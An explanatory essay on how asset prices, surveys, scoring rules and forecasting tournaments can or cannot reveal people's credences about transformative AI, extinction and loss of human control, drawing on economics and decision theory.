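Private bets are small, and people often make them for show. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that the much larger bond market should reflect expectations about AI. People save to have money later, but that money will matter less to them if they expect AI to make them much richer, and not at all if they expect AI to kill them. In either case they save less and borrow more, so the real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate has to rise until there are enough lenders.

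Economists summarise the effect of growth in the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ measures impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. With σ equal to 1, impatience of 1% and growth of 1%, the real rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30% a year, which is how Chow and colleagues define transformative AI that goes well, the rate would be 31%. An annual risk of extinction works like extra impatience, so a risk of 5% a year would raise the 2% rate to about 7%. Growth of 6% a year without any risk would do the same, so a rate of 7% could reflect either expected extinction risk or expected growth.

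This ambiguity matters little for the original project, which was to forecast when transformative AI will arrive, regardless of whether it turns out well or badly. In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

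The data loosely support the link between expected growth and real interest rates. When forecasters in various countries raised their ten-year growth forecasts by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, but changes in expected growth explained no more than a tenth of the changes in rates. For the link with death, Chow and colleagues rely on evidence from people who learned something about their own life expectancy. After a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened lives, people saved more. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. The Huntington's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who skips college may invest the money in something that will outlive them instead of spending it.

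Critics of the theory also appeal to a maxim from card games, "playing to your outs". A player who will lose unless the next card is an ace should play as if it will be, because nothing they do matters otherwise. Similarly, the critics argue, someone who fears extinction should plan for the futures without it, and so should save as usual. The maxim is sound for money that people would spend after the danger, but it leaves out what they could enjoy beforehand.

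We can calculate how much people lose by playing to their outs in a simple case. Suppose someone has $1 million to last 20 years, earns no interest, values spending by Bernoulli's rule, and thinks there is a 50% chance that the world will end after five years. If they played to their outs, they would spend $50,000 a year throughout. Their best plan is to spend $80,000 a year for five years and $40,000 a year after that, but switching to it is worth only as much to them as spending 5.6% more every year under the first plan. The theory is right that they should spend more in the early years, but many people would not rearrange their lives for a gain that small, particularly if they had to borrow at interest to do it. This also weakens Caplan's complaint that people who took their own pessimism seriously would be borrowing heavily.

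Professional investors may not correct the mistakes that ordinary savers make. A trader who thinks long-term rates are too low profits only if other investors come to agree while money is still useful. If the market stays calm until the catastrophe, the trader ties up capital for years and never enjoys the gain. This bet is more attractive to someone who expects public alarm first than to someone who expects a sudden catastrophe.

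High rates would be hard to interpret too, because they have many other causes. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) attributes rising US government borrowing costs to inflation, the growing national debt, doubts about the Federal Reserve and heavy borrowing by AI companies. Even if beliefs about AI did raise rates, those beliefs might not be about growth or extinction. In the model in Maresca's *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), households compete for wealth before AI arrives because they expect wealth to bring a strategic advantage afterwards, and this competition alone can push interest rates up.

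### Bond yields when new models appear

To separate the effect of AI news from other influences, economists can study how bonds move around the release dates of new AI models. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) did this for 15 releases in 2023 and 2024. They measured changes in US bond yields, the returns investors earn by buying at the current price, from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after. They compared the average change with the changes around thousands of randomly chosen sets of dates.

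Long-term Treasury yields fell by an average of more than 0.12 percentage points around the releases. Random dates produced a change as large as the one in 20-year yields only about 2% of the time. One would expect yields to rise if each release had persuaded investors that explosive growth or extinction was closer.

Andrews and Farboodi interpret the fall with a model in which a bond that pays one dollar at a later date has the price

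price = patience × P(humans survive and money still matters) × expected worth of a later dollar, relative to one now, if so

The price depends on the product of the last two terms, so several quite different investors could agree on it. Suppose three of them are perfectly patient, follow Bernoulli's rule and are pricing a ten-year bond:

| What the investor expects | Chance that money still matters | Relative worth of a later dollar if it does | Price of the bond |
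|---|---|---|---|
| Survival for certain, with spending up by 25% | 1.0 | 0.8 | $0.80 |
| A 20% chance of extinction, and otherwise no growth | 0.8 | 1.0 | $0.80 |
| A 20% chance of unlimited abundance, and otherwise no growth | 0.8 | 1.0 | $0.80 |

All three accept a yield of about 2.3% a year. Andrews and Farboodi call the extreme outcomes "doom" and "bliss", and show that in their model no asset price can distinguish between them, because an extra dollar is worthless in both. If the whole fall in yields came from beliefs about extreme outcomes, the average release lowered investors' annual probability of doom or bliss by about 0.13 percentage points. Over 15 releases, that would add up to nearly two percentage points, so investors would need to have started with a probability of at least 2% a year, or raised it between releases. If the fall came from beliefs about growth, and investors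 follow Bernoulli's rule, the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.13 percentage points.

The revised version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) covers 30 release dates up to December 2025. Yields again fell, by more than 0.1 points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases that led forecasters on the website Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. Dropping any one, two or three events does not remove the effect, so investors do appear to respond to AI progress. But it would be strange if news of faster progress made investors think both extinction and abundance less likely, which suggests that other causes are at work.

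One possible explanation for the fall in Treasury yields is that government debt became safer. Lustig, Kung and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue much more than it raises public spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. Good news about AI would then lower yields by making the government more likely to pay its debts, and the fall would reflect optimism about growth. However, if only government debt had become safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened, and Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found no significant change. A later version of their study also considers whether AI might enrich shareholders while leaving the main buyers of bonds worse off.

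Comparing two assets can rule out one of these explanations. Suppose a share and a bond both pay out in the same future year. The chance that money still matters that year multiplies both prices, so it cancels when an investor divides one by the other. As Andrews and Farboodi note, a change in this ratio cannot come from a change in the chance of doom or bliss. The ratio reflects only what investors expect in futures where money still matters.

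### AI shares as insurance

Chow and colleagues think the share prices of AI companies are harder to interpret than interest rates, although share prices seem a more direct guide to what investors expect of AI. The companies that benefit may be privately held, or governments may take their profits. Faster growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate at which investors discount them. Extinction would make the shares worthless, so fear of it lowers prices, while hope of growth may raise them.

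Investors may also buy AI shares because they are afraid of AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models a typical household that faces a small chance each year of a "singularity". Total consumption then rises by half, but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends from AI companies more than triple, while other dividends rise by only a fifth. AI shares therefore pay most when the household is poorest, so it will pay extra for them as insurance. AI agents wrote most of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen warns in the preface that one proposition, about when households would block AI development, is wrong as stated, though the prices do not depend on it.

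The model measures how expensive shares are by the ratio of price to annual dividend:

| Annual chance of a singularity | Chance that a singularity means extinction | AI shares | Other shares | AI ratio divided by other ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.8% | 0 | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.0% | 0 | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

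In Chen's model, a singularity with a chance of only 1% a year doubles the relative price of AI shares. The singularity cuts the household's spending by a quarter, which makes an extra dollar worth about 3.2 times as much to it, given the degree of caution Chen assumes. The risk-neutral probability of a singularity is therefore about 3%, three times the credence. Anyone who took the high price of AI shares as a forecast would overestimate both how likely investors think a singularity is and how much they look forward to it. Similarly, people who worry about AI and also recommend buying Nvidia may be insuring themselves against the future they fear.

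Extinction risk shrinks the premium on AI shares because a household can't use an insurance payout if it is dead. AI shares are 1.7 times as expensive as others in the last row of the table, where the household thinks the risk of extinction is 0.2% a year, or about 2% over a decade. They are also 1.7 times as expensive in the row with a 0.8% chance of a singularity and no risk of extinction. The household can expect to collect in 0.8% of years in both cases, and all the prices are nearly the same. An observer could hardly tell from the share prices whether the household believes there is any risk of extinction.

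### Ross's recovery theorem

The financial economist Stephen Ross claimed in *The Recovery Theorem* (2015) that prices can, after all, reveal beliefs. Ross's idea was to use the prices that investors would pay from each possible starting point, as well as from the present one. Suppose the economy is either ordinary or booming. Tickets that pay a dollar next year cost the following amounts:

| | Ticket pays if next year is ordinary | Ticket pays if next year is a boom |
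|---|---|---|
| Price if this year is ordinary | $0.855 | $0.0475 |
| Price if this year is a boom | $0.095 | $0.9025 |

Let d stand for patience, x for the chance of moving from an ordinary year to a boom, y for the chance of moving back, and k for the worth of a dollar in a boom relative to an ordinary year. Then

d · (1 − x) = 0.855 and d · x · k = 0.0475

d · y / k = 0.095 and d · (1 − y) = 0.9025

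The four equations have four unknowns, and the only solution with sensible probabilities is d = 0.95, x = 0.10, y = 0.05 and k = 0.5. An observer in an ordinary year who looked only at the top row would get a risk-neutral probability of about 5% for a boom. Using both rows, the observer recovers the true credence of 10% and learns that a dollar is worth half as much in a boom as in an ordinary year.

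Nobody can see both rows at once, because the economy is in only one state at a time. Ross proposed inferring the missing row from the prices of longer-dated contracts, assuming that the chances of moving between states stay the same from year to year. His method also assumes that the value of a dollar depends only on the current state, not on how the economy got there.

Jaroslav Borovička, Lars Peter Hansen and José Scheinkman challenged this last assumption in *Misspecified Recovery* (2016). Growth and economic shocks often have permanent effects, so how much a dollar is worth depends on everything that has happened so far. Suppose each year brings a 10% chance of an AI shock that halves a household's spending for good, and the household follows Bernoulli's rule. A dollar is worth twice as much after one shock and four times as much after two. But the household will pay the same prices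 for tickets on next year whether or not there was a shock this year, so Ross's method implies that a dollar is worth the same in both states. It therefore gives the risk-neutral probability of a shock, about 18%, as the household's belief. Borovička and colleagues argue that such permanent effects are large in many standard models of asset prices. They would surely be large for an event that changed who controls the economy.

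Even if Ross's assumptions hold for everything else, his method can't separate impatience from the risk of extinction. If the world may end in any year with probability e, every price in the table is multiplied by 1 − e, because investors can't collect on a ticket if they are dead. The equations then give d · (1 − e) instead of d. A result of 0.95 could come from an investor who discounts next year by 5% out of impatience, or from a perfectly patient investor who thinks there is a 5% chance each year that everyone will die.

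### What a bond price can rule out

Prices can still exclude some combinations of belief and value. Chow and colleagues report that the ten-year real interest rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022. At that rate, an investor pays about 85 cents for an inflation-adjusted dollar in ten years. Suppose the investor buys the bond only for its return, does not prefer later spending to earlier spending, and expects a dollar to be worth no more in ten years than now if humans survive. Then the investor must have put the chance of survival at about 85% or more, since at a lower chance the bond would not be worth its price. Under the same assumptions, someone who put the chance of extinction within the decade at 50% would not have bought it.

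The limit depends on what the investor expects a later dollar to be worth. If they expect it to be worth 1.5 times as much, the same purchase is compatible with a 43% chance of extinction. Under Bernoulli's rule, spending would have to fall by a third for a dollar to become worth that much more, but for a household as cautious as the one in Chen's model, a fall of about 10% would be enough. Many people who fear extinction from AI also expect it to take their jobs if they survive, and they could hold such bonds without contradicting themselves. To set a tighter limit, an observer would have to ask them how much money they expect to live on.

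## What surveys and forecasting tournaments measure when they ask directly

If researchers can ask people how much money they expect to live on, they can also ask how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. A survey answer is not a bet, so it need not depend on what a dollar will be worth to the respondent later. But if the question describes the event by how bad it is, people with the same expectations may answer differently because their values differ. And if the organisers pay for accuracy, the payment may be worth more to respondents in some futures than in others, which can distort their answers.

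### What counts as doom

"Doom" and "existential catastrophe" are value-laden events, meaning that their descriptions include an evaluation. In 2013 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. To apply either definition, a forecaster has to decide which developments would be desirable or what potential is worth having. AI systems that outlived us would arguably be Earth-originating intelligent life, so human extinction followed by a flourishing AI civilisation need not be a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Ord also means his definition to allow for worthwhile successors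 to our species.

Other people use narrower terms. Gowers defines "x-risk" as extinction by AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that estimates of doom may refer to existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment, but lists the estimates side by side, from less than 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It lists 46% for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who gave that figure in 2023 as the chance that humanity will irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the chance that most humans die in that period at 20%.

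Economists have also confused extinction with existential catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Metaculus users put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI contributing about three percentage points. It then gives Ord's estimate of human extinction as one in six. But Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, which includes futures in which people survive, so it and the Metaculus figure are for different events.

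A single set of credences can yield very different values of p(doom). The credences here are invented:

| Future | Credence | Extinction | Extinction or loss of control | Lost potential, if AI successors count as heirs | Nobody lives well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans keep control and prosper | 0.60 | | | | |
| AI systems hold power and people live comfortably | 0.15 | | doom | doom | |
| AI systems hold power and people live in misery | 0.05 | | doom | doom | doom |
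| Humans die out and AI successors lead rich lives | 0.08 | doom | doom | | |
| Humans die out and nothing that can feel remains | 0.12 | doom | doom | doom | doom |
| p(doom) | | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Four people who agreed on every probability in this table could therefore report a p(doom) anywhere from 17% to 40%. One of them could also change their answer without changing any forecast about what AI will do. If the person who asks only whether anybody lives well became convinced that AI systems cannot feel anything, they would count the fourth future as doom along with the fifth, and their p(doom) would rise from 17% to 25%.

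People who agree on p(doom) can also expect very different futures. *The Economics of p(doom)* points out that scenarios with the same p(doom) can differ in economic growth and social welfare. Someone who expects an ordinary economy if doom is avoided has less reason to accept a 20% risk of doom than someone who expects abundance.

When people are asked for the probability of doom, their values determine which futures they count as doom, and so which credences they add together. An interviewer can undo the addition by asking about each future separately. In a bet, values instead change how much weight each credence receives, and no amount of betting can separate the weight from the credence.

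Few surveys ask directly. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports one that did the opposite, asking safety researchers how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for reasons connected with AI. A commenter compared the answers with lower estimates from a 2008 conference, whose attendees had considered only extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI. The commenter doubted that the narrower question could explain so large a difference, but checking this would require knowing how much of the researchers' probability was for extinction and how much was for other bad outcomes.

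### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known survey of experts includes both kinds of question. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the research group AI Impacts collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. It asked them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, ranging from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The shares in the last column come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the full account of the survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

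| Event | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it should not be the likelier of the two, but it received the higher median and mean. Respondents were randomly assigned a version of the question, so the wording must have affected their answers.

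The 9% for an extremely bad outcome is lower than the 16.2% for extinction or severe disempowerment. If everyone regarded both extinction and severe disempowerment as extremely bad, the first figure should be at least as high as the second, particularly since the question about extremely bad outcomes assumed that very capable AI would exist. Some researchers may not consider disempowerment extremely bad in the long run, or may not mind being succeeded by AI. Or people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes may leave less for the worst one. The survey doesn't show whether the gap comes from respondents' values or from the question format.

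Grace and colleagues take the similar medians as a hint that most of the extremely bad outcomes respondents imagined involved extinction or disempowerment. It is still unclear how much of the probability belongs to extinction itself. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that there is some evidence the fraction is low, because some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their comments. She warns that summaries mentioning only extinction can mislead. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, for example, calls the 14.4% in the last row "extinction risk".

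In another part of the survey, researchers rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. False information ranked highest, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Grace and colleagues note that a scenario may be concerning because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that their results cannot distinguish between these reasons. A concern rating therefore depends on both probability and value, much as a bet does.

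Critics have mostly objected to the questions and to who answers them. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a complaint that asking about extinction in this way encourages people to see AI as an existential threat. Grace replies that the invitation did not mention risk, and that the median was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that the result did not come from people already worried about AI, but it does not show that the 5% figure is accurate.

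Answers can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard in which people attending an event on the subject answered a slightly altered version of the first extinction-or-disempowerment question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, and AI had advanced considerably in the two years between the surveys. AI Impacts repeated its own survey in 2024 and said in the FAQ that the results were "coming soon".

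### Replacing doom with a countable event

Forecasters can avoid the evaluation by counting deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel, known as LEAP, of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the round of May and June 2026. The institute defined a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. It then asked how likely AI was to cause one directly, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI is merely a capable assistant. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert answered:

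| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two people with the same expectations should now give the same answer, even if one would welcome AI successors and the other would not. This removes the problem of the value-laden event and makes the numbers much easier to compare.

But the new event differs from the one most people worry about. It excludes a peaceful and permanent loss of human control, which need not kill anyone, but includes an AI-started pandemic that killed 15% of humanity, even if the survivors recovered within decades. How much these figures should trouble us is a further question about values, though we can ask it separately.

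The words "directly caused by AI" also leave room for judgement, so panellists could agree about the deaths and still disagree about whether AI caused them. If progress is rapid, the median expert puts the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100, and attributes about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Some panellists argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the non-AI dangers as largely independent of AI.

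The Forecasting Research Institute does ask some evaluative questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the previous round, in which panellists also assessed AI's overall impact on the United States over the next twenty years. Their answers are useful as opinions, but two panellists who foresee the same changes may rate those changes differently.

### Paying people to be accurate

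Forecasters may answer even a clear question carelessly, so forecasting contests often reward accuracy with a proper scoring rule, a formula for grading a stated probability once the result is known. A rule is strictly proper if forecasters who calculate their expected score from their own probabilities always get a better expected score by reporting those probabilities than by reporting any others (Pruss 2021).

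A common rule pays 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if the event occurs and 1 − q² dollars if it does not, where q is the reported probability. Suppose a forecaster's credence is 0.3. Three possible reports have these expected payments:

Report 0.1: 0.3 × 0.19 + 0.7 × 0.99 = $0.75

Report 0.3: 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × 0.91 = $0.79

Report 0.5: 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.75 = $0.75

If a forecaster with credence c reports a probability q and is paid one dollar minus the squared error, the expected payment in dollars is 1 − c(1 − c) − (q − c)². The forecaster therefore expects to earn the most by reporting c honestly, and a report 0.2 away from c lowers the expected payment by four cents.

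This again assumes that a dollar is worth the same whether or not the event occurs. If a dollar is worth k times as much when the event occurs, the best report for a forecaster with credence c is c·k / (c·k + 1 − c), the same as the price of the ticket on disempowerment described earlier. The scoring rule therefore elicits a risk-neutral probability. For example, a forecaster with a credence of 0.3 and a k of 0.5 should report about 0.18.

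De Finetti hoped to avoid such trouble by keeping the payments small. A gain of a few dollars hardly changes anyone's wealth, so the forecaster's attitude to risk should hardly matter. He called this assumption the hypothesis of rigidity. Kadane and Winkler (1987), in *De Finetti’s Methods of Elicitation*, showed that small payments are not enough when the forecaster has other stakes in the event.

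Suppose an employee of an AI company will have $250,000 if governments sign a treaty to halt advanced AI, and $1 million if they do not. On Bernoulli's rule, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to the employee if there is a treaty. If their credence in the treaty is 0.3, their best report is about 0.63. Cutting the largest payment from a dollar to a cent doesn't change the report, because a cent is also worth four times as much if there is a treaty. Kadane and Winkler therefore add a condition they call the extended hypothesis of rigidity, which requires the forecaster's fortune, apart from the scoring payments, to be independent of the events in question.

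*Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) compares scoring rules, lotteries and promissory notes as ways to elicit a forecaster's credence. If the forecaster's utility is proportional to money, all three elicit the true credence. If it is not, and the forecaster has no other stakes, lotteries still elicit the true credence, but scoring rules and promissory notes do so only in the limit as the payments shrink towards zero. If utility is not proportional to money and the forecaster also has other stakes, all three can fail.

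They report particularly extreme results for a market at equilibrium. The treaty example suggests why. If the employee can buy tickets on the treaty for 40 cents each, they will keep buying until one more is worth exactly 40 cents to them. Their best report under the scoring rule is then 0.40 whatever their credence was, so the researcher would have paid for a number already available from the market.

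The extended condition is reasonable for an expert who forecasts rainfall in a distant country. But few people, if any, have fortunes that would be independent of whether AI takes over most paid work, let alone of whether humans lose control. The people best informed about AI also tend to have the largest stakes in it, through their salaries and shares.

### Hanson's insurance game

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a way to score forecasters who have outside stakes in the events they forecast. His scheme pays them in lottery tickets instead of money. Each ticket adds a small chance of winning one fixed prize, so two tickets are worth twice as much as one, however cautious the forecaster is. In laboratory experiments, Harrison and colleagues found evidence that people paid this way respond as if their utility were proportional to the reward. But the tickets alone do not solve the problem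 of outside stakes, because the prize may be worth more in one event than in another.

Hanson therefore has the forecasters play an insurance game before any of them receives relevant information. At that point they all share the same probabilities, called a common prior, and the researcher knows what these are. In equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own move, the insurance leads each player to act as though they held the common prior and valued a ticket equally in every event.

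Suppose the common prior for some event is 0.2, or odds of one to four. After the insurance game, a player treats tickets as if their credence were 0.2, whatever their outside stakes. The player then receives private information that is three times as likely if the event will occur as if it won't. This raises the odds to three to four, so their best report under a proper scoring rule is 3/7, or about 0.43. From that report, the researcher learns what the information implies for someone who began at 0.2.

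Hanson argues that this is usually what we want from experts, since their information is more useful than their private starting points. But the scheme doesn't reveal what the player believes, and its assumptions suit AI poorly. AI experts already have relevant information, so the scheme can't begin before they acquire it. They also show no sign of sharing a prior, and much of their disagreement may come from different starting points. Finally, insurance can't make a lottery ticket valuable to a player in outcomes where the player is dead.

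### When no one is left to pay

Human extinction is the extreme case of the stakes problem. As with an ordinary bet, k is zero, so a forecaster who cared only about the payment would report 0% for any credence short of certainty. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the more general difficulty that feedback on such forecasts comes slowly and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

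In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) reward forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers, which replace the missing result. The organisers can pay as soon as the answers are in, while the forecasters can still spend the money. The value of a dollar to a forecaster this month does not depend on whether another group's median is 1% or 5%, so Kadane and Winkler's condition holds almost perfectly.

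But the reward now depends on a different event. Someone with a credence of 0.20 in extinction who expects the other group's median to be 0.01 will earn most by answering 0.01. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* argues that answers should be accurate anyway, because if all the forecasters expect the others to aim at the truth, the most accurate answer is a Schelling point, the answer people choose when they need to match each other without conferring. But any other number that everyone expected the rest to choose would be just as stable. For extinction by AI, forecasters might settle on a well-publicised earlier estimate or a figure that sounds respectable.

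Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions whose answers later became known. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those rewarded with a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This shows that people who try to predict each other's forecasts can still forecast accurately when they have evidence about the answer. It cannot show that they do so for extinction, where forecasters who all made the same mistake would receive a perfect score.

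### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the largest use of reciprocal scoring on AI extinction, which took place in 2022. Over several months, 169 superforecasters and experts worked through four stages. They gave their own probabilities and predicted other participants' answers. The organisers also rewarded them for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

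Grace and colleagues quote the median probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |
| Experts on nuclear and biological risks | 2% | 1.00% to 4.03% |
| Experts on AI | 3% | 0.49% to 10.00% |
| Experts on existential risk in general | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14.0% |

These figures cover extinction alone, so they should be lower than answers that include disempowerment or other bad outcomes. The AI experts' 3% is therefore compatible with the AI Impacts survey's 5%, though the superforecasters' figure is about an eighth of the AI experts'.

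Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters and experts did not materially move each other's views in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Reciprocal scores cannot settle which group is right, because a member of either group could predict both groups' medians perfectly and collect the full reward while thinking the other group was badly wrong.

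Short-term questions test forecasters' accuracy more directly, but they cover subjects other than extinction. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress on three benchmarks, including the mathematics test MATH. Anyone whose low probability of extinction depended on slow progress should probably raise it. But the benchmark results provide little evidence about whether very capable AI would kill everyone, or about how well forecasters can predict that.

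The institute also asks about harms that would leave most people alive to check the forecast. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%, so superforecasters are not simply less worried about AI in general. Organisers can reward forecasts of such events without much distortion, since an event on that scale would hardly change what money is worth to most forecasters.

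People can easily mistake a forecast of opinions for a forecast of events, as happened in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked LEAP panellists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the state of AI most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The average expert answered 23%, and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After critics objected in the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute changed its report to match the question. The same answer of 23% could come from someone who is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid, or from someone who sees a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel recognises it and otherwise expects nobody to call it rapid.

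### Whether unpaid answers avoid the problem

AI Impacts offered its respondents $50 regardless of their answers, and most public statements of p(doom) earn no direct payment. Because payment doesn't depend on the answer, asking directly removes the distortion that affects bets and scoring rules. A person who expects never to collect another dollar has no financial reason to say 6% rather than 60%, and a shareholder's wealth does not change the meaning of the question.

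The drawback is that, under expected utility theory, someone who receives $50 whatever they answer has no financial reason to answer honestly or carefully. We have to assume that people usually say what they think when they have no reason not to. This psychological assumption seems more plausible for most respondents than the assumption that money keeps its value through an AI takeover.

Respondents may also care about the effects of their answers. A researcher who dreads extinction could exaggerate the risk to get governments to act, while one who fears regulation could play it down. Their values would then affect their answers through the expected consequences rather than through a prize. This motive should be weak in the AI Impacts surveys, where at least 655 researchers answered each extinction question and one person could hardly move the median. It is probably stronger for a chief executive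 or campaigner whose estimate will appear in the news.

Sensitivity to wording may be a bigger worry than insincerity. The tournament's organisers, in work cited by Grace and colleagues, found that college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. The low answers came from people who first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". A list of examples does not change what anyone values, so state-dependent utility cannot explain the difference.

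Grace doubts that the same effect explains the answers of AI researchers. Someone who thought the chance was one in a million and wanted to give a whole percentage would write 0 or 1, not 5. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than the rest, though one might expect practice with small probabilities to lower them. These are fair points against reading 5% as a clumsy way of writing "almost never", but they don't show whether a researcher who writes 5% had any particular degree of belief before seeing the question.

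## Ways to recover beliefs when utility depends on the state

A researcher who asks people for their credences has to trust the answers. Decision theorists have tried to rely less on such reports by combining ordinary bets with another kind of evidence. Some ask people to rank prospects that nobody could offer them. Others study choices that affect which event occurs, or how choices vary with the information people receive. They all want to learn how much a prize is worth in one state compared with another, because they can then work out the credence from the bets.

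### Ranking hypothetical lotteries

Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, ask the person to rank not only ordinary bets but also lotteries over pairs of a prize and a state, such as "$100,000 and humans have lost control of AI". Each lottery has stipulated probabilities for the states as well as the prizes, so the person's own credences don't affect this second ranking. The preferences it expresses are hypothetical, since they need not correspond to any possible choice.

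In this invented example, someone ranks "$100,000 and humans are in control" highest, with a utility of 100, and "no money and humans have lost control" lowest, with a utility of 0. They are indifferent between "no money and humans are in control" and a lottery with a 90% chance of the best pair and a 10% chance of the worst, which gives "no money and humans are in control" a utility of 90. They are indifferent between "$100,000 and humans have lost control" and a lottery with a 4% chance of the best pair and a 96% chance of the worst, which gives "$100,000 and humans have lost control" a utility of 4.

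| | Humans keep control | Humans lose control |
|---|---|---|
| Utility with $100,000 | 100 | 4 |
| Utility with no money | 90 | 0 |
| What the money adds | 10 | 4 |

The money is therefore worth 0.4 times as much to this person if humans lose control. Now the researcher turns to ordinary bets. The person is indifferent between a ticket that pays $100,000 if humans lose control and a ticket that gives a one-in-ten chance of $100,000 if they keep it. Writing c for the credence in loss of control:

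c × 4 = (1 − c) × 0.1 × 10, so c = 0.2

An observer who saw only the bets and assumed the money was worth the same in both cases would have inferred a credence of about 0.09. The bets reveal the product of credence and utility, and the hypothetical ranking reveals the utility, so dividing the product by the utility gives the credence.

The division makes sense only if the same tastes lie behind both rankings, so Karni and Schmeidler impose a consistency condition. Suppose two hypothetical lotteries give every state the same positive probability and differ only in the prizes they offer in one state. Unless that state is null, the person must rank the lotteries in the same order as the corresponding ordinary acts. For example, someone who prefers a sure $50,000 to an even chance of $100,000 in a hypothetical world without human control must have the same preference when an ordinary act offers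 those prizes in that state. The condition doesn't require tastes to match across states, so unlike Savage's postulates, it allows for a person who becomes cautious or ascetic in one of them.

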